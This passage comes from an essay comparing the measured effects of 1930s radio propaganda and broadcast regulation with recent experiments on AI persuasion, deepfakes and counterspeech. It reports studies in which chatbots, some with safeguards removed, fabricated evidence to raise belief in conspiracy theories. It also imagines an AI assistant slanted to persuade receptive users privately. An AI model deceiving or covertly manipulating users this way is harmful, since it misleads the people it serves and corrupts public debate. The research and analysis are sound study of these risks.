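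Outside researchers used to check such findings. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and the accounts that platforms had removed, and DiResta says it sometimes disagreed with a platform about who was responsible. DiResta isn't neutral either, because she helped run an election project that Trump administration officials accuse of censorship. But her remedy doesn't depend on trusting her. If platforms again gave several independent groups the posts they remove, with the number of real people who saw each one, those groups could check one another's work. Until then, the Clemson researchers' method of counting rare words is one of the few that outsiders can use without a company's help, and it works only when a propagandist picks a detail as unusual as Cartier jewellery.

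## What radio and broadcasting did, and how far the comparison holds

Researchers can say more about the effects of radio propaganda in the 1930s than about the effects of AI propaganda last year. Radio signals fade with distance and hills block them, so two similar towns could have very different reception of the same station. If the towns voted alike while the station stayed out of politics, but voted differently once it took sides, radio is a likely cause. Economists have used such differences in reception to study the effects of radio in Germany, Rwanda, Croatia and the United States.

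### The persuasion rate

Most of these economists report a persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, define it as the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who received a message and weren't already doing what it asked. The formula is

persuasion rate = difference in behaviour ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already persuaded),

where both differences are between a group that the sender targeted and a comparable group that it didn't.

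In one example, a campaign posts reminders to vote, and turnout is 1 percentage point higher in the targeted group than in the other group. That small difference can reflect a persuasion rate of 50 per cent. Suppose only 10 per cent of the targeted group got the reminder, and 80 per cent would have voted anyway. Out of 1,000 people targeted, 100 got the reminder, 20 of those weren't going to vote, and 10 of those 20, or 50 per cent, voted because of it. The persuasion effect among everyone who got the reminder is only 10 percentage points, because it also counts the 80 who would have voted anyway.

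Real persuasion rates are usually lower. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the rate at 15.6 per cent for door-to-door canvassers urging people to vote in New Haven in 1998, and at 1.0 per cent for cards with the same content. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2023) shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate, so the figures for radio may be too high.

### German radio before and after Hitler took it over

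German radio is an unusually good test because its political content changed twice. Until 1929 it broadcast mostly concerts, plays and lectures. The government then added political news that favoured its own side, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. He had never spoken on the radio before, but did so 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

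*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses the position and power of the transmitters to estimate signal strength in each of more than 900 districts. It then compares how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and bad reception, allowing for differences in population, religion, jobs and earlier votes. In 1928, when radio still avoided politics, reception made no detectable difference to the Nazi vote.

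Radio affected the Nazi vote after 1929. The Nazis won 18.2 per cent in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3 per cent without radio. In March 1933, when the stations were broadcasting in their favour, the Nazis won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41.0 per cent without radio. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of their gain since the previous November.

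If four voters listened to each subscriber's set, the persuasion rate was 36.8 per cent for the government's radio in 1930 and 9.8 per cent for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazi figure looks low for a regime known for its radio propaganda. Adena and colleagues point out that the Nazi campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a set. It is also harder to win votes for a party than to turn voters against one, because people who turn against a party can stay at home.

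The March election was only partly free. The Nazis arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. Comparing districts removes the effect of this violence only if the violence was no worse where radio reception was good. Adena and colleagues found similar results when they used older signal maps, and when they accounted for the number of newspapers and cinemas and for Hitler's speeches in 1932.

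Radio also affected how people treated their Jewish neighbours. Before 1942, deportations depended heavily on denunciations by ordinary Germans, and a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength (a typical difference between towns) was associated with 21 per cent more deportations. The propaganda worked best in towns that had murdered or driven out Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had a Jewish community at the time and left it alone, better reception was associated with fewer deportations and fewer anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Adena and colleagues infer that at least some of the effect came from changing minds, because radio shouldn't have reduced denunciations anywhere if anti-Semites had only learned from it that nobody would punish them.

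This history is awkward for both sides of the free speech argument. For three years, keeping the Nazis off the air appears to have reduced their vote, which counts against the view that silencing extremists never works. But in the second half of 1932 the government also put the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry, so the system Hitler took over a few months later was already under state control. Schauer's warning about giving governments this kind of power applies even when a democratic government takes it.

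### How much hate radio contributed in Rwanda

The most disputed case is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu extremists set up in Rwanda in 1993. During the genocide of April to July 1994, which killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, the station called for their extermination. Few Rwandans had televisions, and many couldn't read, so most got their news only from the radio.

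Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages where reception of the station's signal differed because of the surrounding hills. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence, about 509,000 in all. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised participation by 12 to 13 per cent. Nationwide, he attributes the participation of about 51,000 people, or 10 per cent of those prosecuted, to the station. Reception of a different station, which didn't call for genocide, had no such effect.

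Many of these people may never have heard the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 6,000 participants in organised militias to radio coverage in their own village and 16,000 to coverage in neighbouring villages. The station probably persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure only the person who talked to the AI, so they would miss this kind of effect.

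The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he argues that the signal probably missed large parts of the country where killing took place. Most of the killing happened in April, while most of the worst broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. Of the 176 who answered when asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent said it had not. None of the perpetrators surveyed named radio as the main reason. They mostly said that a local official or a group of violent men had come to recruit them. Convicts may lie, but these men had an obvious motive to blame the radio, which makes their denials more believable.

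Straus concludes that radio had a real but marginal effect, mostly by coordinating elites and encouraging the most violent, and he kept to that view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019). His account is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than it looks. A station that only about a fifth of the population could receive at home is unlikely to have caused most of a national genocide, but it could have caused a tenth of it. The prisoners Straus interviewed described recruitment by neighbours, which is also how Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the effect spread.

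Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, disputes the 10 per cent figure. Reception in a village may be a poor measure of what its people heard, because they carried radios to hillside fields and gathered wherever the signal was good. One militia member used to sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear and climb down to tell people the news. Danning also removed radio from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that it predicted the violence just as well. Given two villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4 per cent of the time with radio and 64.5 per cent without.

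Neither point is decisive. If reception measures listening only roughly, the errors would normally make a real effect look smaller. And something that caused a tenth of the violence might barely improve predictions of which of two villages had more of it. But Danning gives reasons to think the errors aren't random, since terrain also influenced where people settled. He also cites another researcher who used the same data for larger areas and found no significant effect. Danning worked for FIRE, the free speech group, when he wrote the article. The broadcasts probably had some effect, but the 10 per cent estimate is much less certain than the precise figure of "51,000" makes it look.

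### A radio priest and an unintended audience

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, mixed populism with anti-Semitism and sympathy for fascism. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, puts Coughlin's audience in the 1930s at 30 million a week. In 1936 Coughlin turned against President Franklin Roosevelt. Wang compared places where terrain made reception better or worse, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by about 2 percentage points. The effect was larger among Catholics and outlasted the broadcasts. Wang told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Coughlin's persuasion rate was about 28 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for Fox News in an earlier study.

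Coughlin was much better at taking votes from Roosevelt than at winning them for anyone else. He promised nine million votes for William Lemke, the candidate of a party he had helped found, but Lemke got fewer than 900,000. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

Serbian public radio appears to have increased support for extreme Croatian nationalists in Croatian villages near the border, an effect its owners probably never intended. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied these villages more than a decade after Croats and Serbs had fought a war. The station made its programmes for Serbs, but the languages are almost the same, and many Croats tuned in, apparently for the music. In 139 villages near the border, and in a larger group of 417, better reception went with more votes for extreme nationalists in the 2007 election. Among the 139, villages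 that could receive the station were also more likely to have anti-Serbian graffiti. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect.

The researchers also randomly assigned 80 Croatian students to listen to different mixes of broadcasts. Those who heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, and the nationalist public station had a larger effect than a more neutral private one. The persuasion rate in the villages was only 3 to 4 per cent, and the effect was the opposite of what Serbian nationalists would have wanted.

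### What the effects depended on

Radio's political effect depended heavily on who controlled what was broadcast. In Germany, much the same transmitters reached much the same districts in November 1932 and March 1933, but radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed within weeks of Hitler taking power.

Listeners' existing attitudes also mattered. Nazi propaganda backfired in towns without a history of anti-Semitism, and Serbian nationalism on the radio annoyed Croats into voting for their own nationalists. Coughlin influenced Catholics more than other people. This resembles Zaller's point that people resist a message when they notice that it clashes with their politics, except that some of these listeners shifted away from the message.

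It is less clear that propaganda needs an audience with no other sources. Rwanda fits that idea, and so does Germany in March 1933, when the Nazis kept every party except their coalition partner off the air. But Coughlin had plenty of rivals, including Roosevelt, a skilled broadcaster, and still had the higher persuasion rate. The highest rate that Adena and colleagues cite, 65 per cent, is for the only independent television channel in Russia in 1999, whose broadcasts discouraged votes for the government's party. A lack of rivals may therefore also make a single dissenting source unusually persuasive.

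Also, researchers chose these cases because something dramatic had happened. Danning mentions a study that found no link between the availability of West German television and protests in East Germany. Still, the claim that people have always exaggerated the power of new media doesn't fit radio very well. Radio's measured effects on elections were a few percentage points, far from mass hypnosis but enough to matter in a close contest.

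### How American law answered radio

American radio stations had needed a federal licence since 1912, but the government could not choose among applicants until the Radio Act of 1927. In 1926, a court ruled that the government couldn't stop stations from choosing their own frequencies, and almost 200 new ones went on the air within months. Stations interfered with one another so badly that listeners in many places could hear nothing clearly. The 1927 act set up a commission to grant licences when this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and barred it from censoring programmes.

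Those two instructions soon conflicted. In 1931 the commission refused to renew the licence of Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who used his station to attack city officials, Catholics and Jews, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Also in 1931, the Supreme Court ruled in *Near v. Minnesota* that a state could not shut down a newspaper that had published similar abuse.

The Supreme Court justified the difference in *NBC v. United States* (1943), a case about rules that limited the big networks' power over local stations. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, so the government has to choose among applicants and may consider more than engineering when it does. Lawyers call this the scarcity argument.

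The economist Ronald Coase objected in "The Federal Communications Commission" (1959) that almost everything people want is scarce, including land and newsprint, yet the government doesn't decide who gets newsprint. Stations had interfered with one another because nobody owned the frequencies. If the government sold rights to the frequencies, they would go to the highest bidders, and officials would have no reason to judge programmes. When Coase put this to the commission, one member asked him whether it was all a big joke. The commission began auctioning frequencies in 1994, mostly for mobile phones.

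Coase's argument explains how to share out frequencies without a censor, but rich owners could still buy most of them. That problem is closer to the worry behind the fairness doctrine. From 1949, the commission required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable hearing. A related rule gave people a right to reply on air if a station had personally attacked them.

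In November 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook demanded free airtime to reply, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took his side. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court agreed, holding that the public's right to hear a range of views outweighs a broadcaster's right to speak. The Court's reasoning is very close to Meiklejohn's model of free speech as a town meeting, with the FCC acting as moderator.

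But both parties saw that they could use the commission's rules to put pressure on broadcasters. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, showed in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that Cook's complaint grew out of a Democratic campaign against right-wing radio. The Democratic National Committee had helped to promote Cook's book, and its allies monitored hostile stations and demanded time to reply. Bill Ruder, who had worked in the Kennedy administration, told Friendly that the aim had been to make such broadcasts too expensive to continue. By their own count, the organisers won 1,678 hours of free airtime in 1964. In 1970 Charles Colson, an aide to the Republican president Richard Nixon, met the heads of the television networks and reported that uncertainty about the commission's rules had made them nervous.

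The commission concluded in 1985 that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, since one programme could oblige them to give away airtime for another. It stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill to write it into law. News and talk radio, much of it conservative, then grew quickly, as one would expect if the doctrine had held such programmes back. But music was also moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast.

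The Supreme Court never extended the scarcity argument far beyond broadcasting. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a right-of-reply law for newspapers, even though most cities by then had only one or two papers. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down most of a law against indecent material online and found that the internet was hardly a "scarce" commodity, since anyone with a phone line could reach a worldwide audience.

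Private broadcasters, rather than any of these laws, took Coughlin off the air. CBS stopped carrying him in 1931, and he built his own network by buying time from independent stations. In 1939 the broadcasters' trade association adopted a code that discouraged stations from selling time for controversial opinions, and most of his stations dropped him. A few private companies could do this because he couldn't reach a mass audience without them, and they could have shut out anyone else whose views they disliked in the same way.

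### Many speakers, few listeners

The table compares the main media by what each costs a speaker and what each lets the audience do. Its last row covers propagandists who use AI but have no audience of their own.

| Medium | Cost of entry | Cost of one more listener | Number of speakers | Tailoring | Chance of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Low for a leaflet, high for a daily paper | Paper and delivery | Many small, few large | By edition | Slow, usually in another publication |
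| Radio | High, usually with a licence | Almost nothing within range | Few | By region and programme | Poor, unless a station gives time |
| Television | Very high, usually with a licence | Almost nothing within range | Few, then more with cable | By region and channel | Poor, unless a station gives time |
| Social media | Almost nothing | Nothing if users share, otherwise the price of an advert | Billions | By interests and behaviour | Immediate, but the same people may not see it |
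| Generative AI | Almost nothing | Up to several dollars for a conversation | Almost anyone | To each person, during the conversation | The listener can argue, but rivals may not know of it |

Radio gave a small number of speakers a mass audience. Once a station was on the air, it could reach a million more listeners at no extra cost, and those listeners had few other stations to choose from. AI lets a very large number of speakers produce content cheaply, but it doesn't give them an audience. Coughlin would have gained little from a machine that wrote his sermons, because his advantage was his audience of 30 million.

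A chatbot may well be about as persuasive to each listener as a broadcast, but reaching each listener with a chatbot costs far more. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot conversation still had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks. If 40 per cent of people had agreed with the chatbot beforehand, which is an invented figure, the persuasion rate would be 5 ÷ 60, or about 8 per cent. The rate for Nazi broadcasts in 1933 was 9.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures survey answers and the second measures votes.

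The closest parallel to flooding is the American airwaves of 1926. Listeners struggled to hear any of the stations that went on the air that year, even though nobody had silenced them. Congress responded with a rule about who could use which frequency, which was defensible as long as it dealt only with interference. It became dangerous when officials began to ask whether a preacher's opinions served the public interest. The parallel is imperfect because two stations on one frequency ruin each other's signal, whereas a reader can skip a thousand posts and still read the one she wants.

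### Assistants with a mass audience

The owners of the most popular AI assistants are the exception because they resemble radio stations. More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies run the best-known products. Each company pays a lot to build its system and then almost nothing to reach another person. If radio is a guide, these companies are the speakers to worry about, and whoever controls one can change what its assistant says roughly as quickly as Hitler changed German radio.

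A slanted AI assistant could avoid one of radio's weaknesses. The Nazis had to send the same broadcast to tolerant and anti-Semitic towns, and it backfired in the tolerant ones. An assistant could push an argument only on people likely to accept it and give everyone else a neutral answer. Its conversations are also private, so opponents have less chance to object than they had with Coughlin, whose broadcasts anyone could hear.

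Radio listeners could tell what everyone around them had just heard, which is harder to learn from a private conversation with an AI. Part of RTLM's influence probably came from showing who was in charge and that killers would go unpunished. Someone chatting alone with an assistant learns much less about what their neighbours will do. AI users can also switch sources more easily. An American who distrusts one assistant can open another in seconds, or run an open-weight model at home, while a German who turned the dial in March 1933 would have found the same government on every domestic station.

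Suppose an AI assistant were as persuasive as Nazi radio. According to the AP-NORC poll, about 55 million American adults had used AI to learn about the 2026 ballot or planned to. If half of them didn't already favour the owner's candidate, a persuasion rate of 9.8 per cent would win about 2.7 million votes, roughly five times the 550,000 changed minds implied by Kalla's result for quiet persuasion. Getting close to the larger figure would take a more obvious slant, which a government that controlled every popular assistant could risk more easily than a company with rivals.

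Researchers could better estimate how AI assistants affect voting if they found a natural experiment like the hills that blocked radio signals in some places. One might arise when a phone maker installs an assistant on some models months before others, or when a company changes an assistant's political answers in one country but not across the border. Comparing how otherwise similar people voted before and after would show how the assistant affected the whole electorate, including people who heard its arguments only from a neighbour.

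## Whether true speech can still answer false speech

Brandeis had one remedy for a radio priest, a swarm of fake accounts or a slanted assistant, which was to answer them. People who trust that remedy may be making any of three claims:

- Truth wins on its own merits, even against a speaker with more money or a louder voice.
- Truth wins when both sides have equal means of making their case.
- Open debate makes mistakes, but fewer than officials would make if they chose what the public could hear.

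Mill rejected the claim that truth wins on its own merits. Brandeis's argument depends on something close to the claim that truth wins when both sides have equal means to speak. Schauer's depends only on the claim that open debate separates truth from falsehood better than officials do. We can learn a good deal about the first claim from experiments with AI, something about the second, and very little about the third.

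### Methods that favour the side that is right

In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric, because bad people punch as hard as good ones. Documentaries are symmetric too, because a health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least among wise and charitable people, because the side that is right can usually find stronger evidence. Being right doesn't help a side that relies on symmetric weapons, so it can win only "by coincidence".

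Alexander admitted that debate is slow and doesn't scale. It needs two people who want to talk, respect each other, keep to the subject, have no audience to impress and are open to persuasion. A chatbot can hold a million private, patient conversations at once, which removes the problem of scale. But an instruction to persuade fixes the chatbot's conclusion in advance, so AI may have scaled up debate, or only rhetoric that looks like debate. One way to find out is to have the same model argue for both true and false claims.

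### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In the first large experiment, AI argued only for the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence in three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total, while a control group talked to it about something else. In the first of two main studies, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than it did in the control group. About 27 per cent of those given the counterarguments came to doubt their theory, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect was just as large two months later, whereas more than half of AI's effect on policy opinions fades within a month.

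People didn't need to trust machines for chatbots to reduce their conspiracy beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues work even when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI.

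*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence in all but one experiment, where they told it to be accurate.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for the theory |
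|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

When the AI was free to lie, it was about as effective at raising people's belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so truth had no consistent advantage on average. Lying doesn't seem to explain why the AI was persuasive, since of the three newer models in the table, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most.

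Truth did better on some other measures. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Truth also had a clear advantage in what people said they would post. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. When the AI argued for a theory, the share who would publicly support it rose by at most 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with claims they might have to answer for.

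These were mock posts, so the experiment measured intentions. If people behave the same way with real posts, a false belief that someone picks up from a chatbot may spread slowly, because that person keeps it to themselves. But that protection matters less if a swarm of fake accounts does the posting.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at spreading conspiracy theories and almost as effective as before at refuting them. In about 15 per cent of conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often it argued against it. A later model, GPT-5.2, mostly did the same without being told to be accurate. When researchers told it to promote a theory, belief in that theory fell by 14 points.

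By default, AI is therefore about as persuasive for false claims as for true ones, but a developer can give truth an advantage. Alexander attributes truth's advantage to listeners who can tell good reasons from bad, but listeners here rarely notice false claims, so the advantage comes mainly from the company that trains the model. It disappears when somebody removes the safeguards, as researchers did for the first experiment. Even an accurate model can mislead by choosing which facts to present, as an outlet can with one well-chosen opinion poll. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points after researchers told it to be accurate.

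### How large truth's advantage is

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy from 70.2 per cent to 55.1, and its arguments for right answers raised it from 70.2 to 82.4. The arguments for wrong answers therefore had the larger effect, at 15.1 points compared with 12.2.

However, most people already had the right answer, so truth had fewer people left to persuade. The persuasion rate that economists use for radio allows for this:

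- For right answers, 12.2 ÷ 29.8 = 41 per cent.
- For wrong answers, 15.1 ÷ 70.2 = 22 per cent.

By this measure, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it argued for the truth. The rates for human persuaders were 26 per cent when they argued for the truth and 11 per cent when they argued against it, a slightly larger advantage. In a second experiment, with some different questions, the rates for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 were 34 and 23 per cent.

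A liar can roughly cancel a two-to-one advantage for truth by reaching twice as many people. When most of the public starts out right, falsehood also has more potential converts than truth. So the claim that truth wins on its own merits looks wrong, although truth seems to start with an advantage where people know something about the subject.

### When AI argues both sides

In most of these experiments, people heard only one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge claims about the disease after hearing from either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. The debaters took opposite sides for three rounds, cited sources and answered questions. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

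The debates raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy barely changed with the lone adviser, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Debate mostly helped by keeping people who were already right from changing their answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of sessions with one adviser but only 9 per cent of debates. Debates also raised sceptics' accuracy, from 62 to 69 per cent, so they didn't only help people who already trusted official science.

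*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as the risks of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser again produced no gain. People had only two answers to choose from, so their final accuracy was less than 8 points better than chance. When the researchers combined the answers of groups of people in a weighted vote, accuracy rose further, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

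These results give modest support to the claim that truth wins when both sides have equal means. But the contests were unusually fair, because each side had the same model and the same number of turns, and the judge read both. Outside the laboratory, a single journalist may have to answer a thousand accounts spreading a false claim. People may also ask a chatbot to judge the argument to save time, and debate helps less reliably when a chatbot is the judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall could have been chance.

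Equal access to AI might not make both sides equally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. This favours truth only where those beliefs are true, and it gives the company that trains the model some influence over which side wins.

### Ninety genuine witnesses

Both sides can use AI to write more arguments, but not all speech works by argument. Suppose 100 posts describe falling ill after a leak at a chemical plant. Ninety are true, and somebody fabricated the other ten. A reader who can't tell them apart should give each post a 90 per cent chance of being genuine, which is good enough for most purposes.

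Now AI makes fabrication almost free, and the number of fabricated testimonies rises to 200. The chance that a given testimony is genuine falls to 90 ÷ 290, or 31 per cent. If the reader keeps believing the testimonies, she will be deceived more than two times in three. If she stops, she will ignore 90 people who are telling the truth, although nobody has censored them.

Counterspeech doesn't help much here, because AI can write a thousand more arguments that the leak was real but can't add to the ninety genuine witnesses. Fabricated testimonies can also serve the plant's owner without convincing anyone. The owner could gain by inventing victims and then letting a journalist expose them, because readers would start to doubt the real victims.

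Checking can restore trust if it is accurate enough. For 90 per cent of accepted testimonies to be genuine again, a check would have to pass genuine ones 20 times as often as fabricated ones. For instance, it might pass 80 per cent of the genuine ones and 4 per cent of the fakes, leaving 72 real testimonies and 8 false ones. A reporter who visits the town might manage that, but a reader looking at photographs on a phone can't, because people are now close to chance at spotting AI images. People would then depend more on reporters and other intermediaries, and witnesses whom no reporter visits would find it harder to be heard.

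Fakes also help liars, who can dismiss real evidence as fake when the public knows that fakes are common. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Thousands of people and many cameras had been there, so reporters could easily show that the photograph was real. It would be much harder to prove that the only recording of a private conversation was real.

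In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians can keep support by dismissing true reports of scandals as misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who did this kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent when the report was written, but the tactic didn't work against video. The experiments predate widely available, convincing AI video, so false denials may work better against video now.

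General distrust is harder to measure, but several studies suggest that doubt about false information spreads to true information. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed British people a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people less likely to believe true statements as well as false ones.

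Warnings about AI may have the same drawback. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, whereas a simple label did little. A chatbot that refutes conspiracy theories is also meant to persuade, so the same warning could weaken it. An opponent can deliberately weaken such a chatbot by making it seem politically biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, this worked even against a chatbot instructed not to fabricate evidence.

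But people don't always respond to deception by distrusting everything. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people grew warier of Claude only when it argued for wrong answers, and followed its right answers about as often as before. The reader of the 290 testimonies, unlike the people who took the quiz, knows none of the answers.

### A lie about a medal, and the time to answer it

American law relies on counterspeech most explicitly in the case of Xavier Alvarez. At a 2007 meeting of the water board in Claremont, California, Alvarez, a new member, falsely introduced himself as a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. He had also claimed to have played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings and married a starlet. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim to have received a military medal.

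The Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Alvarez*. Kennedy (2012), writing for four of the six justices in the majority, gave two main reasons. First, a law that restricts speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means that would work. The government hadn't shown why counterspeech would fail, and it could also put a list of medal winners online. Second, if this law stood, the government could draw up a list of subjects on which lying is a crime, with no clear limit. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but thought a narrower law might survive. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the law put no valuable speech at risk.

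Kennedy's point about counterspeech depends on the facts of the case, which suited it very well. In a passage quoted in *Instant Analysis* (2012), on Josh Blackman's blog, Kennedy notes that people saw Alvarez as a phony even before the FBI investigated. Once the lie became public, people mocked him online, the press reported it, and a fellow board member called for his resignation. Alvarez had lied under his own name about something an official record could disprove, and nobody had to make a decision that depended on his claim before the truth came out.

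Judges have since applied the reasoning to elections, which do have a deadline. In Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI*, the media scholars Chip Stewart and Jeremy Littau describe lower courts that struck down laws against false campaign speech in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts. Each court cited *Alvarez* and named counterspeech as the less restrictive remedy. Stewart and Littau think AI deepfake bans would mostly fail for the same reason, but they also doubt that good speech can counter synthetic content that drowns it out.

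Brandeis's condition that there be time to reply matters most in these cases. The false video about James Talarico, for example, came out after early voting had begun. But a shortage of time makes censorship harder too. The courts that struck down the state laws noted that officials couldn't resolve complaints in the last weeks before a vote, so an accusation of lying could become a campaign trick.

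Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments show what counterspeech can do when there is time for it. After the AI without safeguards had argued for a theory, a second AI conversation told people that they had been misled and corrected the false claims. The false argument had raised belief by 13.6 points, and the correction lowered it by 19.2, leaving it about 6 points below its starting level. An equally effective correction would have to reach about 71 per cent of the people deceived (13.6 ÷ 19.2) to bring average belief back to that level. If it reached only 10 per cent, average belief would still be almost 12 points above it.

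Few real corrections reach 71 per cent of the people who saw a lie, and even fewer reach them within minutes. AI can draft a correction in seconds, but whoever publishes it still has to get the attention of the people who saw the lie. More hopefully, readers can now seek out the correction themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people now bring AI into public political arguments, where its answer appears next to the claim. That helps only if somebody has already established the facts, and nobody had when chatbots repeated the lie about Talarico.

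### How accurate officials would have to be

None of these experiments tests the claim that open debate errs less than official selection, because none includes an official. Rahman and colleagues' figures do allow a rough estimate of how good an official would have to be. Imagine that an official decides which side of each COVID-19 claim the public may hear, and people respond as they did to the lone adviser. They ended up right 83.9 per cent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37.4 per cent of the time when it argued for the falsehood. If the official picks the true side with probability *q*, the public's accuracy is

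83.9*q* + 37.4(1 − *q*) per cent.

The debates produced 70.1 per cent, which the official matches when *q* is about 0.7. An official who is right less than 70 per cent of the time would therefore leave the public worse informed than open debate does.

Officials could easily be more than 70 per cent accurate about who holds the Medal of Honor, because there is a list. They might not be that accurate on disputed questions, especially when the answer affects their own careers. An official's mistakes would also affect everyone at once and silence the people best placed to correct them.

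But the 70 per cent threshold assumes that everyone hears both sides. Suppose flooding leaves half the public hearing both sides and the other half hearing only the falsehood. The public's average accuracy falls to about 54 per cent, and an official who picks the true side only 35 per cent of the time would match it. Cheap persuasion can therefore weaken the case for open debate even if officials get no better at judging what is true. In this example, though, getting the true side to everyone would restore the 70 per cent without requiring an official to decide which side is true.

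### What would settle it

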